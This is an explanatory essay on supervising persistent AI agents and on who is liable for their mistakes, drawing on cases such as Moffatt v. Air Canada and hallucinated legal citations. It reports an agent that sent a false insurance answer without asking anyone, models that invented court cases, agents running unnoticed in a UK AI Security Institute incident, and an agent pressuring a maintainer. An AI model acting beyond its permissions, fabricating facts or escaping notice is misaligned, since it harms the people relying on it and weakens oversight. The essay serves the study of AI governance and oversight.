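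A Dot looks through the connected apps for ways to help when the user isn't working with it. OpenAI calls this "proactive research" and limits it to read-only tools (Reynar, 2026, *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*). In one of OpenAI's examples, a tester's Dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved.

According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the user sets the goals and decides what a Dot may do alone. It also describes custom rules, a separate check before a Dot acts, and required approval for sensitive actions. The user therefore has to review requests as they arrive and revisit the rules, which may no longer suit the work months later.

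The tester could check the invoice against his own records, since he knew what he had written. He would have found it harder to spot a second forgotten invoice that the Dot had missed, because an approval request covers only what the agent found. An agent with read-only access can't change anything while it searches, but a misunderstood email can still lead to a bad proposal.

### Oversight when nobody is watching

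A user who is away while an agent runs can still decide in advance what it can do and check its work later. This gives the user more options than the observer role, which offers only a log and an off-switch.

**Limits** are the most useful safeguard before anything goes wrong. If the treasurer had let the agent read the inbox and draft replies but not send them, the questionnaire would have waited for a person. The block on checkout in *Worse Together* is a tested example of a limit that the software enforces. OpenAI reports that in tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, confirmation requests and automated review both reduced unintended outcomes such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely. Those tests didn't cover people using Dots, who may approve requests without reading them.

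**Logs** need to record what started each run, which saved notes it used and what each tool did, since the agent's own summary may leave out failures. With such a log, the treasurer could trace June's questionnaire back to May's note. But a person or a program has to read the log, and Gurram's automatic monitor was no better than chance at picking out wrong answers.

**Alerts** bring a person back when something unusual happens. In the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, which was not a controlled test, staff took three days to notice the agents and then only an hour to stop them. An alert would probably not have helped with the questionnaire, because filling in a form doesn't look unusual.

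**Sampled audits** can find ordinary-looking mistakes, if the auditor chooses the sample well. If a job contains a serious error with probability p, and a check finds such an error with probability q, then checking n jobs finds at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

Suppose the agent handles 300 jobs a month and 1% contain a serious error. If q is 0.7, checking 30 jobs at random has only a 19% chance of finding any of the errors. But if only 30 of the jobs sent something or changed a record, and all the serious errors were among those, p would be 10% for that group, and checking those 30 would raise the chance to 89%. The numbers are invented, but the treasurer would clearly do better to read everything the agent sent than to pick jobs at random.

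**A stop control** has to cancel future runs as well as the current one. With a team, it also has to reach every agent, because stopping the manager may leave the others working. OpenAI's listed safeguards for its own persistent agents include giving each agent an identity, sealed-off environments, automated review and tools for observing the agents. A separate identity lets someone cancel an agent's login without locking out the person it works for.

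The treasurer can test the stop control before relying on it by scheduling a harmless job for the next morning, pressing stop, and checking at lunchtime that the job didn't run.

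## Who is answerable when something goes wrong

In June, the treasurer's always-on agent told the insurer that the lunch club doesn't deliver meals. Suppose a volunteer then knocks down a cyclist while delivering lunch, and the insurer refuses the claim because of that answer. The treasurer could have prevented the wrong answer by not letting the agent send forms. The company that built the agent could have made it ask the treasurer before answering an insurer from an old note. The treasurer probably had a duty to check what went out in the charity's name, but the charity may have to pay the cyclist, even if the trustees never knew the agent existed.

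An error therefore raises three separate questions: who could have prevented it, who had a duty to prevent it, and who pays for it. The answer to each may be the user, the developer that built the system, or the deployer, which is the organisation that puts the system to use. Deployers include a charity with an agent and an airline with a chatbot on its website. A product can also have two developers, one for the model and one for the application around it.

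### A company's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. A link in the same reply led to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused to give a partial refund.

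In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of this. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website.

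The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on the site. Moffatt could have prevented the loss, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A practical argument for this is that the airline could correct its chatbot once, while every customer would have to check it separately. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

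The case settles less than people sometimes suppose. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot may not have used a language model, since the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out and the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Air Canada relied on contract terms it never produced, so a company that produced a clear clause might do better. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a general chatbot that misdescribed another company's policy, because the chatbot's developer isn't selling that policy.

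### Invented cases in court

Lawyers are in almost the opposite position to Moffatt, because checking is part of their job. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers in New York used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When their opponents and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The judge imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm, partly because they had defended the fake cases instead of correcting the record.

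Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about invented material of this kind. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. The quarterly total fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 376 in the third quarter, with 117 so far in the fourth, and Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. The database has grown by 150 entries since 10 October, more than the fourth-quarter total, so some of the additions must be older decisions, and the decline may turn out smaller.

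The 2,334 entries include people who represented themselves and lawyers with no recorded professional sanction. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the 1,492 American entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587, and only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. Where a lawyer's entry included a sum of money, the median was $3,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that self-represented people are also the majority worldwide. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the database can't show how often lawyers make this mistake.

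Using a respected tool hasn't excused lawyers from checking its output. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer used CoCounsel, a research product from Westlaw, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which research tools that retrieve real legal sources still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These cases leave open whether developers are also to blame, because a judge deciding whether to sanction a lawyer isn't deciding a claim against the company that made the tool.

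Unchecked output can also harm people other than the user. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers, who had uncovered false citations that he should have caught himself, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a client's murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, as The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports. The client had far more at stake than a fine, and probably had little chance of catching the error.

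### The defence that the AI acted by itself

Air Canada's argument would probably fail in California under AB 316. Since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, covers deployers and users as well as developers. The state Assembly gave the bill final approval by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), despite opposition from a technology trade group and the California Chamber of Commerce.

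The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Even with the ban, the injured person generally still has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. The defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

Suppose the charity were in California and lost $100,000 because of the false questionnaire. The agent's developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent wrote the answer without being told to. But the developer could point out that the treasurer had let the agent send forms unreviewed. If a jury put 70% of the fault on the charity and 30% on the developer, the developer would owe $30,000. The developer would owe nothing if the jury decided it had taken ordinary care.

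The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). This might protect someone like the software maintainer whom an agent pressured during the UK AI Security Institute's tests. A treasurer who chose to use an agent might not count as a third party.

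### Duties that apply before any harm

Courts usually divide up a loss after it happens, but for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act divides the work of preventing one between the provider (the Act's term for the developer) and the deployer. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. These measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

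Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, as the website SAIG explains. An employer that gives an untrained temporary worker hundreds of decisions an hour to approve would probably breach this duty, however carefully the worker tried to read them. Neither article settles who compensates an injured person, but IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that, once harm occurs, how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions will matter. Clear instructions could therefore protect the provider as well as help the overseer.

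Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both, mainly because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and asylum decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an older hiring system for years without complying with either article.

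The same regulation weakened a training duty that already applies to all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. This helps small charities, which can't do much more than offer training. But an organisation can now meet the duty even if the person who approves an agent's actions can't judge them.

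MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement from the country's digital ministry, presents its guidance on agents as recommendations to organisations. According to FutureCIO, the framework advises them to limit an agent's powers in advance and to define "significant checkpoints" where a person must give approval. Mondaq adds that organisations should divide responsibility among managers, product teams and security teams, and use contracts to divide it with outside companies. This advice is useful for a bank buying an agent but less useful for a small charity, which usually has to accept the developer's standard terms.

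### How the answers change across the four mechanisms

The table applies the three questions to mistakes that the treasurer has made or narrowly avoided. The last two columns give only likely answers, because contracts and national laws differ.

| Mistake | Who could have prevented it | Who probably had a duty | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory dialogue: the treasurer cancels cover after wrongly deciding that the charity is over-insured | Treasurer, by reading the policy; developer, by making the model ask more questions | Treasurer | Charity |
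| Task assistance: the comparison table has the wrong excess | Treasurer, by opening the quote | Treasurer | Charity |
| Tool-mediated interaction: a hidden setting searches for £1 million of cover instead of £5 million | Application's developer, by asking for the amount; treasurer, by opening the link | Both | Charity, perhaps with a claim against the developer |
| Agentic workflow: the agent cancels the old policy before buying a new one | Developer, by holding the cancellation for approval; charity, by requiring a second approver; treasurer, by withholding the login | All three | Charity at first, then perhaps shared according to fault |

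As the system takes over more of the work, the user has less control over what goes wrong, because software that someone else designed performs more of the important steps. Who pays changes much less, because the charity bears the loss first in every row and can recover any of it only by bringing a claim that may cost more than it is worth. Agents therefore create the largest gap between the people who control the risk and those who pay for it.

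The first row would be different if the treasurer had asked an insurer's chatbot about that insurer's policy. That is close to Moffatt's situation, and the insurer might well have to pay.

### Should the law require approval?

In its February 2026 study of how people supervise agents, Anthropic argued against rules that prescribe a particular way of working, such as making people approve every action. In a passage that Heil quotes, Anthropic wrote that such rules "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer to focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent effectively and intervene.

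The best evidence for this view is the experiment in which paid testers blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic offers approval of a whole plan instead of repeated prompts. A compulsory click could even make matters worse by creating a record of human judgment that nobody exercised. A law that requires one method might also discourage developers from using a better one, such as automated review.

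Supporters of mandatory approval have good arguments too. An inspector can easily test whether a product asks before it makes a payment, but would find it much harder to establish whether someone was "in a position" to intervene, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. Monitoring also comes too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone, such as sending an email. Even if nobody reviews a request properly, it gives someone in the organisation a chance to know about the action before it happens. And if people approve dangerous commands because the prompts are confusing, the companies that designed them should improve the prompts before asking lawmakers to drop the approval requirement.

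Anthropic's argument could be right, but its commercial interest in longer runs is a reason to want evidence from other organisations. Developers also have a legal reason to keep some prompts, because a record of the user clicking "allow" helps them when courts divide a loss according to fault. A company might therefore remove the prompts that annoy customers and keep the ones that protect it in court, which may not be the ones that users can judge best.

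The two sides disagree less about a rule that requires approval for only a few actions. Article 14 requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must check the result. Singapore's checkpoints are also selective. About 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so a rule limited to those would require approval for roughly one call in 125. Someone would still have to decide which actions need approval, and might easily leave out an insurer's questionnaire.

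A rule that requires approval only for some actions still assumes that the person can judge the request. Lawmakers could make developers show that users can do this by planting bad requests and measuring how many ordinary users refuse them. The autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose could record the result. If most users approved the bad requests, the developer would have to improve the approval prompt or remove the agent's ability to take that action. This seems better than requiring approval for every action or trusting developers to decide when people can intervene, though nobody has tried making it a requirement.

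### Blaming the last person to click

Many people think it is unfair to blame whoever gave the final approval if they lacked the time, information or power to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the means to do it. The court cases support the claim, with some important exceptions.

In a Delaware case from November 2026, three lawyers put their names to a brief that cited invented authorities. The local counsel said he had received it at the last minute. The judge found that all three had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The local counsel had also accepted responsibility, so it isn't clear how much the lateness helped him. The outcome seems fair. Firms would have a reason to send every brief late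 if lateness cancelled the duty to check, but the lawyers who caused the delay had more control over the error.

Moffatt had an excuse because he had no reason to suspect the chatbot, but the lawyer in *Farris* could have looked up the cases. People who represent themselves are harder to judge, since they may not know where to look or that models invent cases. Courts have treated them inconsistently. Charlotin's database includes an Australian appeal in which the court imposed no penalty because the man had no lawyer, and an American case in which the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's costs.

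The people with the least power can also get the blame. A Colorado lawyer discovered before a hearing that his filing contained fake cases, didn't tell the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. An employee whose manager expects fast approvals may be in a similar position to the intern's, except that the employee's name is on the approval.

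Organisations may try to protect themselves with policies and training. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 people. The court spared the firm and made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally, whereas the firm in *Mata* shared the penalty. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he could hardly claim ignorance. When he learned that his quotations didn't exist, he removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases. A junior employee's training certificate, though, would be weak evidence that the firm had also allowed enough time to check.

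A fairer test is whether a careful person with the same screen, the same few minutes and the same authority could have caught the error. If not, the blame should go to whoever set those conditions. The paid testers are hard to judge by this test, because a careful reader could have refused many of the dangerous commands, yet the testers let through about 86% of them overall. Each tester may have been a little careless, but when mistakes are this common, punishing one tester would probably do less to prevent the next one than changing the prompt or the agent's access.

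Nobody clicked to approve the false questionnaire, because the agent sent it without asking anyone. The treasurer's mistake was giving the agent permission in March to deal with anything about insurance, despite having plenty of time to think and full power to refuse. The developer may also have made a mistake by offering that permission without warning that it included answering the insurer's questions.
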